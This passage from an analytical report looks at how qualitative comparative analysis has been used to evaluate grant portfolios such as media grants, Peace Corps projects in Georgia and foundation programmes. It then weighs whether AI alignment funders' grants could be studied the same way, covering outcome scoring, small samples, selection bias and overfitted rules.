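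The same is true of explanations that staff give afterwards. In Tanzania, long journalistic experience was associated with getting no response. Local staff explained that many older journalists had trained under a repressive political system and that some were too set in their ways to take a mentor's advice. They may be right, but staff could have explained a link between experience and success just as easily.

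Much of the scoring relied on a survey of the journalists, who were asked, for example, how far their story focused on wrongdoing. The evaluators turned the four possible answers directly into membership scores. Pattyn and colleagues admit that coding the stories themselves would have been more objective, but they lacked the time and money. For Tanzania, there was an independent analysis of the content of most stories, while the existing data for Kenya came from the journalists and programme staff.

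The evaluators also raised the threshold for high education because almost every Kenyan journalist passed it when a diploma was enough. They lowered the score for a diploma to 0.44 and gave a bachelor's degree 0.88. This restored the variation that QCA needs, though "high education" then meant high compared with other Kenyan journalists.

Their practical advice would apply to most funders:

- **Explain the purpose early.** Staff in both countries expected an evaluation that would judge them, and some were sceptical of one meant for learning. The evaluators began with a training session, partly to persuade them to share information about stories that got no response.
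- **Collect more than the first analysis needs.** Contradictory rows showed that the early conditions, which were mostly about the journalist, left out the content of the story. A second survey would have been difficult, so the evaluators had asked about every condition that might conceivably matter.
- **Keep outsiders close to the projects.** External evaluators rarely know the cases well enough to set thresholds or resolve contradictions alone.

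Oxfam's evaluators ran into a similar problem when they used QCA to review the charity's campaigns. People who know the method often have little experience of evaluation, especially of advocacy. In that review, Oxfam counted 15 cases that had expanded civil society groups' freedom to operate and eight that had changed policy. It concluded that most of the activities had succeeded, which left relatively few failures for comparison.

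### Small projects in Georgia

An evaluation for the US Peace Corps, which sends volunteers abroad, can be checked much more closely because its data table is published. From 2010 to 2019, Peace Corps volunteers in Georgia ran 270 projects with budgets of up to $2,500, such as summer camps and school computer rooms. Dershem, Komakhidze and Berianidze (2023), in *Simple but not simplistic*, worked with programme staff on a rubric, a set of written standards for rating each project as poor, adequate, good or excellent. For a good or excellent rating, those running a project had to have considered whether its work could continue and at least partly handed it over to the community. Eighty-two projects (30%) were rated good or excellent and counted as successes.

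The evaluators then chose 30 projects for a crisp-set QCA, 12 successes and 18 failures. The successes were eight of the 21 excellent projects and four of the 61 good ones, and the failures were eight of the 31 poor projects and ten of the 157 adequate ones. Choosing so many extreme cases makes differences easier to see, but it probably also makes the conditions seem to predict success better than they would across all 270 projects.

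Staff and other stakeholders suggested 40 conditions, which the evaluators cut to ten. The 30 projects filled 28 of the 1,024 possible rows in the truth table. No row was contradictory, but only two rows held more than one project, so outcomes assigned by coin toss would also have produced no contradictions a quarter of the time.

The evaluators showed programme staff all three types of solution and asked which made most sense. Staff strongly preferred a combination from the intermediate solution with five conditions:

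- The volunteer or a partner had assessed local needs.
- The project's main aim was to build people's skills.
- A qualified local person ran the training.
- An influential local person backed the project.
- The volunteer had help with administration and logistics.

All five projects with this combination succeeded, which gives a consistency of 1.0 and a coverage of 0.42. The other seven successful projects lacked at least one of the five conditions, and only the influential backer and the help with logistics were present in all 12 successes. These data don't support Dershem and colleagues' conclusion that the five conditions were necessary and worked only as a package.

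Rick Davies, an evaluator whose software Dershem and colleagues had used to pick case studies, reanalysed the data and found that a needs assessment alone did better. The table also includes the shorter combination from the parsimonious solution.

| Rule for predicting success | Successes found (of 12) | Failures wrongly included (of 18) | Projects classified correctly (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
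| All five conditions | 5 | 0 | 23 |
| Needs assessment and local trainer | 6 | 0 | 24 |
| Needs assessment | 9 | 2 | 25 |

Davies argues that the best rule depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A brain surgeon needs a rule with almost no false positives, while an investor can accept many as long as the gains outweigh the losses. A funder making $2,500 grants is more like the investor, so it would lose more by rejecting seven good projects than by funding two bad ones.

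The needs assessment also has the strongest statistical support. If successes had fallen at random, the chance of at least nine of the 11 projects with an assessment succeeding would have been about 1 in 1,600. Multiplying by 20, to allow for the presence or absence of each of the ten conditions, gives about 1%. The chance of all five projects with the full package succeeding would have been about 1 in 180, but this figure needs a much larger correction because ten conditions allow thousands of combinations of that length.

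Record-keeping could explain part of the pattern. Older projects often had poor documentation, and the evaluators rated a project as good or excellent only if the files contained enough evidence. Missing records could also make it look as if nobody had assessed local needs. In the published project list, nine of the 11 projects with a needs assessment started in 2016 or later, as did eight of the 12 successes. But the difference remains among the later projects alone. Eight of the nine with an assessment succeeded, and none of the three without one did.

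As with success, a simpler rule works better in the separate analysis of failure. Dershem and colleagues report that projects usually failed if they had neither a needs assessment nor activities to attract participants. Of the 17 such projects, 14 failed (consistency 0.82, coverage 0.78). But the lack of a needs assessment alone has higher consistency (0.84) and coverage (0.89). The evaluators write that some projects without an assessment succeeded because they offered good incentives, but the two projects in the QCA that had incentives and no assessment both failed. They could also have reported a rule with no exceptions, since all nine projects without help on logistics failed.

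By going back to individual projects, the evaluators learned things that weren't in the truth table. Two successful job-training projects had skipped the needs assessment because opinion polls already showed that people wanted jobs. Three others succeeded without a local trainer, apparently because the volunteers spoke Georgian well enough to do the training themselves. The programme could act on the first finding by telling volunteers that knowing the need is what matters, however they find out.

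### Two analyses without QCA

Other funders have looked for patterns in their grants with simpler or different tools. Fiennes and Owen (2017), in *Towards A Science of Philanthropy*, examined ten years of work by the ADM Capital Foundation, a Hong Kong funder of environmental and child protection projects in Asia. They compared success rates for one feature at a time. Of 65 projects, the foundation had rated only two as "low", so Fiennes and Owen grouped these with the "medium" ones and counted only "high" as success. The published comparisons cover 52 projects:

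| | Successful child protection projects | Successful environmental projects |
|---|---|---|
| All projects | 14 of 30 | 17 of 22 |
| Less than $30,000 a year | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| $30,000 to $60,000 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 6 |
| More than $60,000 | 5 of 11 | 5 of 7 |
| High non-financial support | 5 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| Medium non-financial support | 1 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| Low or unspecified support | 8 of 18 | 14 of 17 |

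Fiennes and Owen describe their findings as "few and generally weak". Grant size made no clear difference. Restrictions on how the money could be spent were associated with lower success in child protection but not in environmental work. Longer environmental projects did better, but this may be because funders keep supporting projects that go well. They also report that high non-financial support was associated with success in both programmes, but the environmental result depends on only three projects. Since 17 of the 22 environmental projects succeeded, three chosen at random would all have been successes 44% of the time.

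QCA would probably have produced a tidier answer from these data, but the evidence behind it would be no better. "Environmental project and high non-financial support" has a consistency of 1.0, so an evaluator could report it as a sufficient combination with a coverage of 3/31, or 0.10. But comparing one feature at a time can't show whether, for example, long grants help only when they are also unrestricted, so the lack of findings doesn't rule out combinations that matter.

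Civil Society Challenge Fund (2015) describes a British aid fund's decision-tree analysis of its last 60 projects, covering 53 features and 21 outcomes. The software splits the projects by one feature, such as whether they trained local government staff, then splits each group again until most projects in a group share an outcome. Each branch is a combination of features, much like a QCA route, but the method doesn't require a full truth table or near-perfect consistency.

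The analysts built their rules on 35 projects, then tested the 39 simplest on 25 projects whose data arrived later. Of these rules, 37 did better than chance. This is encouraging, since worthless rules would beat chance only about half of the time. But it's weaker evidence than 37 separate successes would be, because the analysts tested every rule on the same 25 projects.

Random guessing was also a weak baseline. One rule predicted that a project would be more effective if its latest risk rating showed no issues and its finance rating showed at most minor ones. The rule applied to 81% of projects and was correct for 78% of them, compared with 53% for random guessing. But this means at least 63% of all projects were more effective, so predicting success for every project would have been correct at least that often. The fund manager also provided both the ratings and the effectiveness scores,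 and may have rated favoured projects well on everything.

### Scoring, failures and new cases

The people who scored these projects often had a stake in them:

| Portfolio | Main source of the scores | Comparison group | Test on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish R&D subsidies | Agency records, later also interviews with companies | Companies without income from the research | No |
| African companies | Consultants and staff who had supported them | Lower-ranked companies | No |
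| Media grants | Journalists' survey answers, plus content analysis in Tanzania | Stories with little or no response | No |
| Georgian small projects | Evaluators, with programme staff reviewing the ratings | 18 projects rated poor or adequate | No |
| ADM Capital Foundation | The foundation, with checks by Fiennes and Owen | Projects rated medium or low | No |
| Civil Society Challenge Fund | The fund manager | Less effective projects | Yes, 25 later projects |

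Income from sales is the outcome least open to interpretation, though companies and the agency still had to decide which income came from the subsidised research. None of the evaluations describes hiding the outcome from the people who scored the conditions. In Georgia, for example, one person could have read the applications for evidence of a needs assessment while another rated the completion reports.

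All six analyses included less successful projects, but these were not always failures. Fiennes and Owen mostly compared good projects with reasonable ones, and the evaluation of African companies compared higher-ranked cases with lower-ranked ones. Such comparisons may show what makes a decent project better, but a funder that wants to avoid complete failures would need data that includes more of those failures.

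Several of the evaluators had new cases on which they could have tested their results. The Georgian team had already rated 240 projects that it left out of the QCA, and could have scored another 30 for needs assessments alone. In the evaluation of African companies, the team repeated its analysis after the portfolio had grown, but analysed all the companies together instead of testing the earlier patterns on the new ones. In Poland, the second study used different companies, but the evaluators had also changed the conditions. Model 1 separated microenterprises from all larger companies, while Model 2a separated large companies from all smaller ones, so the second result neither confirms nor refutes the first. Krupnik and colleagues recognise this trade-off and advise evaluators to keep the scoring rules the same if they want to check an earlier result. They hope that others will test their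 final model on different subsidies.

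## Could a funder's alignment grants be analysed this way?

An evaluator who wanted to apply the method of CDKN's study to AI alignment grants would soon run short of outcome data, because alignment funders publish long lists of the people and organisations they paid but very little about what the grants led to.

### What the funders' records contain

The most useful outside review covers the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants for work on AI safety and other long-term risks. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked at 28 grants at least two years after the fund had made them. He skipped five because of possible conflicts of interest and sorted the other 23 into these categories:

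| Result | Grants |
|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 |
| As successful as expected | 5 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 |
| Not successful | 3 |
| Very little information | 6 |

Sempere searched Google and two online forums for each grantee, contacted few people, and judged each grant against its own purpose. He published only two of the assessments. One grant paid for YouTube videos about alignment, and he rated it more successful than expected because average views had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000. The other supported a community centre in Moscow, and he rated it as successful as expected, relying largely on the organiser's own account. He kept the rest private, partly to avoid embarrassing people whose risky projects had failed, so outsiders can't check those assessments.

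The success rate depends heavily on the six grants with little information. Of the 23 grants, 11 (48%) did at least as well as expected if those six all failed, and 17 (74%) did if they all succeeded. Sempere was at first inclined to count a lack of information as failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. An evaluator therefore can't safely score a lack of information as failure, and QCA can't use a grant that has no outcome score.

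The LTFF had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million by the time its managers decided to close it in 2026, according to EA Funds, which housed it. *Review of past grants*, a forum post by someone who had gone through the public database, criticises the lack of reports on outcomes. Its main example is a $100,000 grant for a video game about an AI safety problem, which had left no trace online almost two years later. EA Funds may have better evidence internally, since Sempere mentions reviews that grantees send in.

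Insiders have mostly written about the grants that stood out. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal (2023) named seven public grantees as examples of great grants when she stepped down as the fund's chair, but gave no matching list of disappointments. *Reviewing AI safety regranting* (Richardson, 2025) covers grants made through Manifund, a platform that gives experts budgets to hand out. It includes some poor fits, but Richardson chose which grants to discuss. Lists like these provide good case studies but are a poor basis for estimating success rates.

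Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has a more systematic record. Its staff can attach predictions to a grant, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will reach a milestone within a year. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) counted 2,850 such predictions across all the causes the organisation funds. Of the 1,345 that were ready to score, staff had marked 382 as true and 361 as false. But a true prediction doesn't mean the grant succeeded. A grantee may hire two analysts on schedule and still produce research that nobody uses. In the public listing, the entries on Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* page give only a title, an organisation, a focus area, an amount and a date.

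The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises the funder Jaan Tallinn on which grants to make, also publishes its recommendations but not the outcomes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counts 89 recommended organisations and estimates that 86% of the money went to AI. Nearly every grant in the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) is for "general support". An evaluator would struggle to score such a grant because it pays for everything an organisation does and has no single result to trace.

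The best records may come from the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The fund awarded its first 60 grants in February 2026, according to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). Each grantee has to submit a final report, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says the Alignment Project's team will check whether the grantee met all the agreed outcomes. The funded projects are too recent for anyone to know whether other researchers will use their results.

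None of these reviews uses QCA. Only Sempere's assigns an outcome category to every grant in a defined set, and just 17 of the 28 grants received a clear verdict.

### Designing a study of 24 grants

A funder could do better with its own files. Suppose it gives an evaluator the records of 24 finished alignment research grants. The evaluator leaves out grants for videos, community centres and career changes because they could not have produced the outcome being studied.

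The outcome is that another team built on the result within two years of the end of the grant. The four conditions are all things the funder could have known when it made the award:

| | Score 1 if |
|---|---|
| Track record | Before the award, the lead researcher had publicly released a finished project of the same kind |
| Named user | Before the award, someone outside the team had agreed in writing to try the result |
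| Checkable goal | The application described a result specific enough for a stranger to tell later whether the team had achieved it |
| Access | On the award date, the team had all the models, data and computing its plan required, or needed none |
| Success (the outcome) | Within two years of the end of the grant, a team with no members in common used the method, data, code or finding in its own public work |

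Each condition has some reason behind it. Sempere noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better. Demand from policymakers was the best single predictor in CDKN's portfolio, and the nearest equivalent for an alignment grant is a named user. A checkable goal may help a team finish something others can use, and an experimental project can't start on time without access.

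The rule for success should also specify that running a paper's code on a new model counts, but citing the paper in a list of related work doesn't. If the grantee's former supervisor leads the second team, the evaluator should record that and check whether the findings change when the grant is left out of the analysis.

The order of the work matters as much as the rules:

1. The evaluator writes down the scoring rules, and which way each condition should work, before anyone looks up an outcome.
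2. An assistant prepares a file on each grant from documents that existed on the award date, and removes names where possible.
3. Two coders score the conditions separately, then settle their disagreements. They also mark every project they recognise.
4. Two other people trace the outcomes without seeing those scores. They contact the grantee before they score a project as unused.
5. Only then does the evaluator put conditions and outcomes together in one table.

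Alignment is a small field, so coders recognising the projects they score will be a problem. Coders from a neighbouring field, such as computer security, would be less likely to recognise them, but would need help judging what counts as a project of the same kind. If the coders recognise many projects, the evaluator can rerun the analysis without those grants.

Write-ups of old award decisions can supply some of the evidence. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) gives reasons for grants to 21 recipients. These reasons were written at the time, so hindsight can't have shaped them, but they were meant to explain why the fund said yes and may leave out doubts. Bergal explains that the fund later stopped requiring detailed write-ups because its managers were overwhelmed with applications.

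A new funder could collect most of this on its application form. The Alignment Project asks applicants for their five most relevant previous outputs, their collaborators, and their deliverables with a timeline. But every applicant must list deliverables, so "has a planned deliverable" would be true of all 60 grants and useless as a condition. Before looking at outcomes, the evaluator should therefore try the rules on a few files and tighten any that nearly every grant passes.

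### What 12, 24 or 60 grants could show

Even if every configuration were equally likely, 24 grants would on average leave three or four of the 16 rows empty and about five more with only one grant. Real grants cluster, so more rows would be empty.

By Marx and Dusa's benchmark, 24 grants is plenty for four conditions. If coin tosses generated the data, a table of this size would have no contradictory rows only about once in 2,000 tries. Other kinds of finding are much more likely to arise by chance.

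Suppose 18 of the 24 grants had a checkable goal, and six grants succeeded. If having a checkable goal made no difference, the formula for spurious necessary conditions gives a 14% chance that all six successes would still have had one. If only three grants succeeded, the chance is 40%. With four unrelated, equally common conditions, the chance that at least one looks necessary is 45% with six successes and 87% with three.

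The next table compares three portfolio sizes. The first three rows are averages that assume all configurations are equally likely, and the last two assume that three-quarters of grants have the condition.

| | 12 grants | 24 grants | 60 grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rows (of 16) | 7.4 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Rows with one grant | 5.9 | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Rows with three or more grants | 0.6 | 3.0 | 11.7 |
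| Chance that a condition looks necessary by luck, if a quarter of grants succeed | 38% | 14% | 0.6% |
| The same chance, if only three grants succeed | 38% | 40% | 41% |

Increasing the sample from 12 grants to 60 fills the truth table. But if there are still only three successes, the larger sample gives no more protection against a spurious necessary condition, because the number of grants with the rarer outcome limits that protection.

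A funder with few failures should be wary of sufficient conditions, just as one with few successes should be wary of necessary ones. If only three of 24 grants failed and six of the 24 had a named user, all six would have succeeded by luck 40% of the time, so a named user would easily look sufficient for success.

Sempere's review is almost exactly this size. Of the 17 grants with a clear verdict, six were more successful than expected. If "as successful as expected" also counts as success, failure becomes the rarer outcome, also with six cases. Some of those grants were for videos or community work, so a study restricted to research would have fewer cases.

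An evaluator can learn more from 24 cases if half are successes and half are failures. If a quarter of a funder's grants succeed, the evaluator could trace outcomes for 48 grants, keep all 12 successes and draw 12 of the 36 failures at random. The chance that a condition shared by 18 of the 24 cases looks necessary by luck then falls to 0.7%.

Balancing the sample makes combinations look more reliable than they are. Suppose a combination had six successes and six failures among the 48 grants. Only a third of the failures stay in the sample, so the evaluator would see about six successes and two failures, a consistency of 0.75 instead of the true 0.5. Before reporting any combination as sufficient, the evaluator should score its conditions for the 24 failures that were left out.

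With 60 grants, the evaluator could also look for a pattern in 40 and test it on the other 20, which few evaluators of other portfolios have done. But if a quarter of the grants succeed, the test set would contain only about five successes, so the test could more easily show that the pattern fails than confirm that it holds.

### Applications the funder rejected

All these calculations leave out the applicants who got no money. The LTFF accepted 37.4% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023, according to its payout report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues. The Alignment Project was much more selective, making 60 awards from more than 800 applications, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

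Selection can hide a condition that matters. Suppose applicants divide equally into four groups, according to whether they have a track record and whether they have a strong idea. Projects succeed 80% of the time with both, 50% with one and 20% with neither. Across all applicants, those with a track record succeed 65% of the time and those without one 35%, a gap of 30 percentage points.

Now suppose the funder rejects everyone who has neither a track record nor a strong idea. Every funded lead without a track record then has a strong idea, so that group succeeds 50% of the time. The gap in success rates between leads with and without track records shrinks to 15 points, although track records are as valuable as before.

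Personal connections could have a similar effect. A former LTFF manager, commenting on Bergal's post, wrote that the managers relied heavily on personal networks, so applicants they knew were much more likely to get funding. If strangers had to meet a higher standard, the few who were funded may have been unusually strong, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that being unknown to the managers helps a grant succeed.

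When a funder always rejects a certain kind of application, the matching row of the QCA truth table is empty, and the parsimonious solution may treat that row as a success. The evaluator should therefore mark which rows are empty because of the funder's policy.

The best remedy is to include applications that nearly got funded. The Alignment Project shortlisted 101 proposals, and all of them went through a full assessment, so it should have detailed files on the 41 it turned down. Some of those teams will have found money elsewhere, and an evaluator could trace their results as they would for funded teams. The evaluator could also learn from the teams that never started which kinds of applicant the funder discouraged, though not whether their projects would have worked.

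Outsiders can't analyse most funders' grants this way. The Long-Term Future Fund has described applications it narrowly rejected, but only in fictionalised form, to protect the applicants. Even accepted grants can be missing from the public data, since 52 grantees in the payout report asked the fund not to publish anything about their grants.

### Grants that share people or funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list shows how grants can overlap. At least eight grants on the list go wholly or partly through one charity, Ashgro. Two of these support different projects of the same research network, and the same people may well have shaped both. Sharing a charity may mean little by itself, because the charity may only handle the accounts.

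If the 24 grants came from 12 teams, and each team's two grants had the same conditions and outcome, the six successes would count as only three independent ones. The chance that a condition looks necessary by luck would then rise from 14% to 38%.

The simplest remedy is to treat a renewal and the original grant as one case. For grants that are more loosely connected, the evaluator can list who worked on each, then rerun the analysis leaving out one team at a time. If the main finding disappears when one successful team is left out, it only describes that team.

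One grant can also contribute to another's success. In a small field, the "other team" that builds on a result may have the same funder, which may have introduced the two teams. The success is still real, but it is weaker evidence of the research's quality than use by an unconnected team would be. The evaluator could repeat the analysis, counting only use by teams with a different funder.

When a project has several funders, it can be unclear which of them to credit for its success. Richardson describes Manifund's experts as the first, though not the biggest, funders of Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later recommended $276,000 for Timaeus. If each funder studied its own portfolio, both could count the same result.

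Funders could avoid this by pooling their files and treating each project as one case, whoever paid for it. Pooling would also bring in more successes, which a single funder may lack. It would only work if the same coders scored every file by the same rules, because one funder may credit an applicant with a "strong track record" while another calls the same applicant a "promising newcomer".

### A few successes may matter most

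QCA counts each success once, however large it is. But in its announcement of the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, EA Funds says it expects most grants to yield little or nothing and "the occasional home run" to make up for the rest.

Suppose a funder made eight grants with a checkable goal and eight without. Six of the first group produced something modestly useful. In the second group, one did too, and another founded a line of research worth 50 times as much. If each grant is scored only as a success or a failure, the first group has six successes to the second group's two, even though the second group produced 8.5 times as much total value. A funder that followed this scoring would stop making the kind of grant that had produced most of the value.

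An evaluator could instead define success as an exceptional result, but very few grants would then count as successes. If 18 of the 24 grants have a condition and two grants are exceptional, both will have that condition by chance 55% of the time. Fuzzy scores don't solve the problem, because a membership score can't go above 1, however exceptional the result.

An evaluator would do better to leave the exceptional grants out of the QCA and study each one closely. The evaluator can then use QCA on the ordinary grants to examine what separates modestly useful projects from those that nobody used, and tell the funder that the results don't explain the largest successes.

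Grants may differ even more in size than in results. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) announces a $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. The LTFF granted less than a quarter of that in total over nine years. It would make little sense for a truth table to count Resolution and a six-month stipend as one case each, so an evaluator should compare grants of roughly similar size.

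### Slow results in a changing field

The outcome in the 24-grant study takes years to observe. If an Alignment Project grantee starts in spring 2026 and works for a year, the two-year window closes in spring 2029. Scoring earlier would repeat the mistake of the first Polish study, which measured income too soon.

The field is changing quickly. When the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) started in 2017, few other funders supported AI safety, according to its *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Coefficient Giving alone committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It has also shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator.

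These changes can affect both the conditions and the outcome. When more researchers work in the field, someone is more likely to use a given result, so a recent grant may succeed where an identical one from 2018 failed. Access to large models or skilled programmers may also matter more in some years than in others. A pattern that holds across all 24 grants could simply reflect which ones were recent.

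To check whether the main finding depends on the award period, an analyst can split the grants into an early and a late group and see whether the finding points in the same direction in both. This is simpler than adding the award period as a fifth condition, which would leave about 15 of the 32 truth-table rows empty with 24 grants, even if all configurations were equally likely. Every grant should also have the same two-year window, because older grants would otherwise have had longer to succeed.

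Some projects change course so much that the original goal no longer applies. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* describes a team that was funded to write software for checking the designs of clinical trials. The team wrote the software and showed it to drug regulators, then switched to AI safety research after OpenAI released GPT-4. Under the rules above, another team's use of the trial software would count as success, but use of the later safety research would count only if the grant had helped to pay for it. The evaluator should decide which work counts before tracing any outcomes, because it will be tempting to credit the grant with whatever went well.

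### Results that show what doesn't work

A project can be worth the money even if nobody builds on what it produces. If a team shows convincingly that a popular method for detecting deception doesn't work, other teams may quietly drop it. Nobody's code will include the result, and under the 24-grant rules the project would probably count as unused.

The evaluator could add a third category for informative negative results. A project would qualify only if the team had published enough detail for others to judge the test, and someone outside the team said the result had changed their plans. Without the second requirement, the team behind any failed project could claim that it had been informative.

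The evaluator can then run the analysis twice, counting these projects first as successes and then as failures. If four of the 18 failures were informative, the first run would have ten successes instead of six. Conditions that appear in both solutions don't depend on the funder's view of negative results. If a condition such as a named user appears only when these projects count as failures, it may help research spread without making the research more informative.

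### Who decides that a grant succeeded

The people who know most about a grant are usually the ones who chose it. At Coefficient Giving, the same person typically makes a prediction and later scores it. Prieto warns that staff may unintentionally choose easy predictions or settle ambiguous ones in their own favour. Staff often leave predictions unscored until a grant comes up for renewal, and 45% of the predictions that were ready to be scored had no true-or-false score. If disappointing grants are less likely to come up for renewal, the scored predictions may make the grants look more successful than they were.

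Outside judges would help, but in slides about its predictions, Open Philanthropy gives three reasons why they're hard to use:

- Some of the information is confidential.
- Outsiders lack the background to judge very detailed claims, and would have to get it from the staff.
- Demanding outsiders could damage the funder's relationships with grantees.

The second reason is weaker for the outcome proposed here, because an outsider can more easily check whether another team used a piece of software than whether a grantee made good progress. Confidentiality and the small size of the field are still obstacles. Sempere had to skip five of 28 grants even though he worked from public information. A reader commenting on the LTFF's closure expected that many recipients of its remaining money would be friends or former colleagues of the people allocating it.

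As a compromise, staff could score every outcome and outsiders could rescore a random third, which would be eight of 24 grants. If they disagree on more than one of the eight, the funder should pay outsiders to rescore the rest, because a single wrong outcome can change a solution. The Alignment Project could do the same with its final reports. Its team checks these against agreed outcomes, so it will know whether a grantee delivered what it promised, but someone else would have to find out whether anybody used the work.

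### What a funder could do with the results

Before looking up any outcomes, the evaluator can ask the funder's staff to go through the 16 rows and write down which kinds of grant they expect to succeed. This step may bring the most reliable benefit, because it can reveal disagreements that staff may not have noticed in years of working together. For example, one grantmaker may believe that a strong track record is enough, and another that it's worthless without a named user.

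There is reason to check their expectations. Prieto calculated a Brier score, the average squared error of predictions, of 0.217 for Open Philanthropy's staff. Zero is perfect, and answering 50% to everything would score 0.25. Staff usually took only seconds or minutes to make a prediction, so they might do better with more time, but the score suggests that quick impressions of individual grants contain limited information.

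A truth table is also good for finding counterexamples. If a grantmaker believes that newcomers never produce anything useful, one successful newcomer refutes the belief, provided the scores are right. This doesn't depend on how evenly the grants are spread or on how common success is. A grant that met all four conditions and still failed is equally worth knowing about, since it may point to a cause nobody had thought to include.

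The table can also help the funder choose grants for close study. The most useful pairs of grants share three conditions but differ in the fourth and in the outcome. The 16 rows form 32 pairs that differ in only one condition. If all configurations were equally likely, 24 grants would put at least one grant in each row of about 20 of these pairs, and 12 grants would do so for about nine. By interviewing both teams in a few such pairs, an evaluator may learn whether the named user made the difference or the successful team had some other advantage.

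Using the results as a rule for selecting future grants is much harder to justify. Suppose three of the 24 grants had both a track record and a named user, and all three were among the six successes. For a combination chosen in advance, this would happen by chance 1% of the time. But four conditions allow 80 combinations, and multiplying by 80 to allow for the search raises the figure to 79%. The funder would be basing its policy on a pattern in three grants that it might well have found only because it searched so many combinations.

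Even a real pattern might stop holding once a funder used it to choose grants. Once applicants learn that the funder favours proposals with named users, they will collect letters from friendly researchers who have no firm plans to use the work. The funder would also be applying the pattern to every applicant, not only those who had passed the old selection, and some would be unlike anyone it had supported before.

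A funder that still wants a rule should test it before relying on it. It could write the rule down, keep choosing grants as before, and record for each new award whether the rule would have approved it. After two or three years, it could compare the rule's record with its staff's predictions. This is easier if the funder keeps its methods stable. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, so the first 60 grants may have no second group to compare them with. The Transformative AI Fund is better placed to try this because it is only now setting up its procedures and plans to publish quarterly reports from the start.
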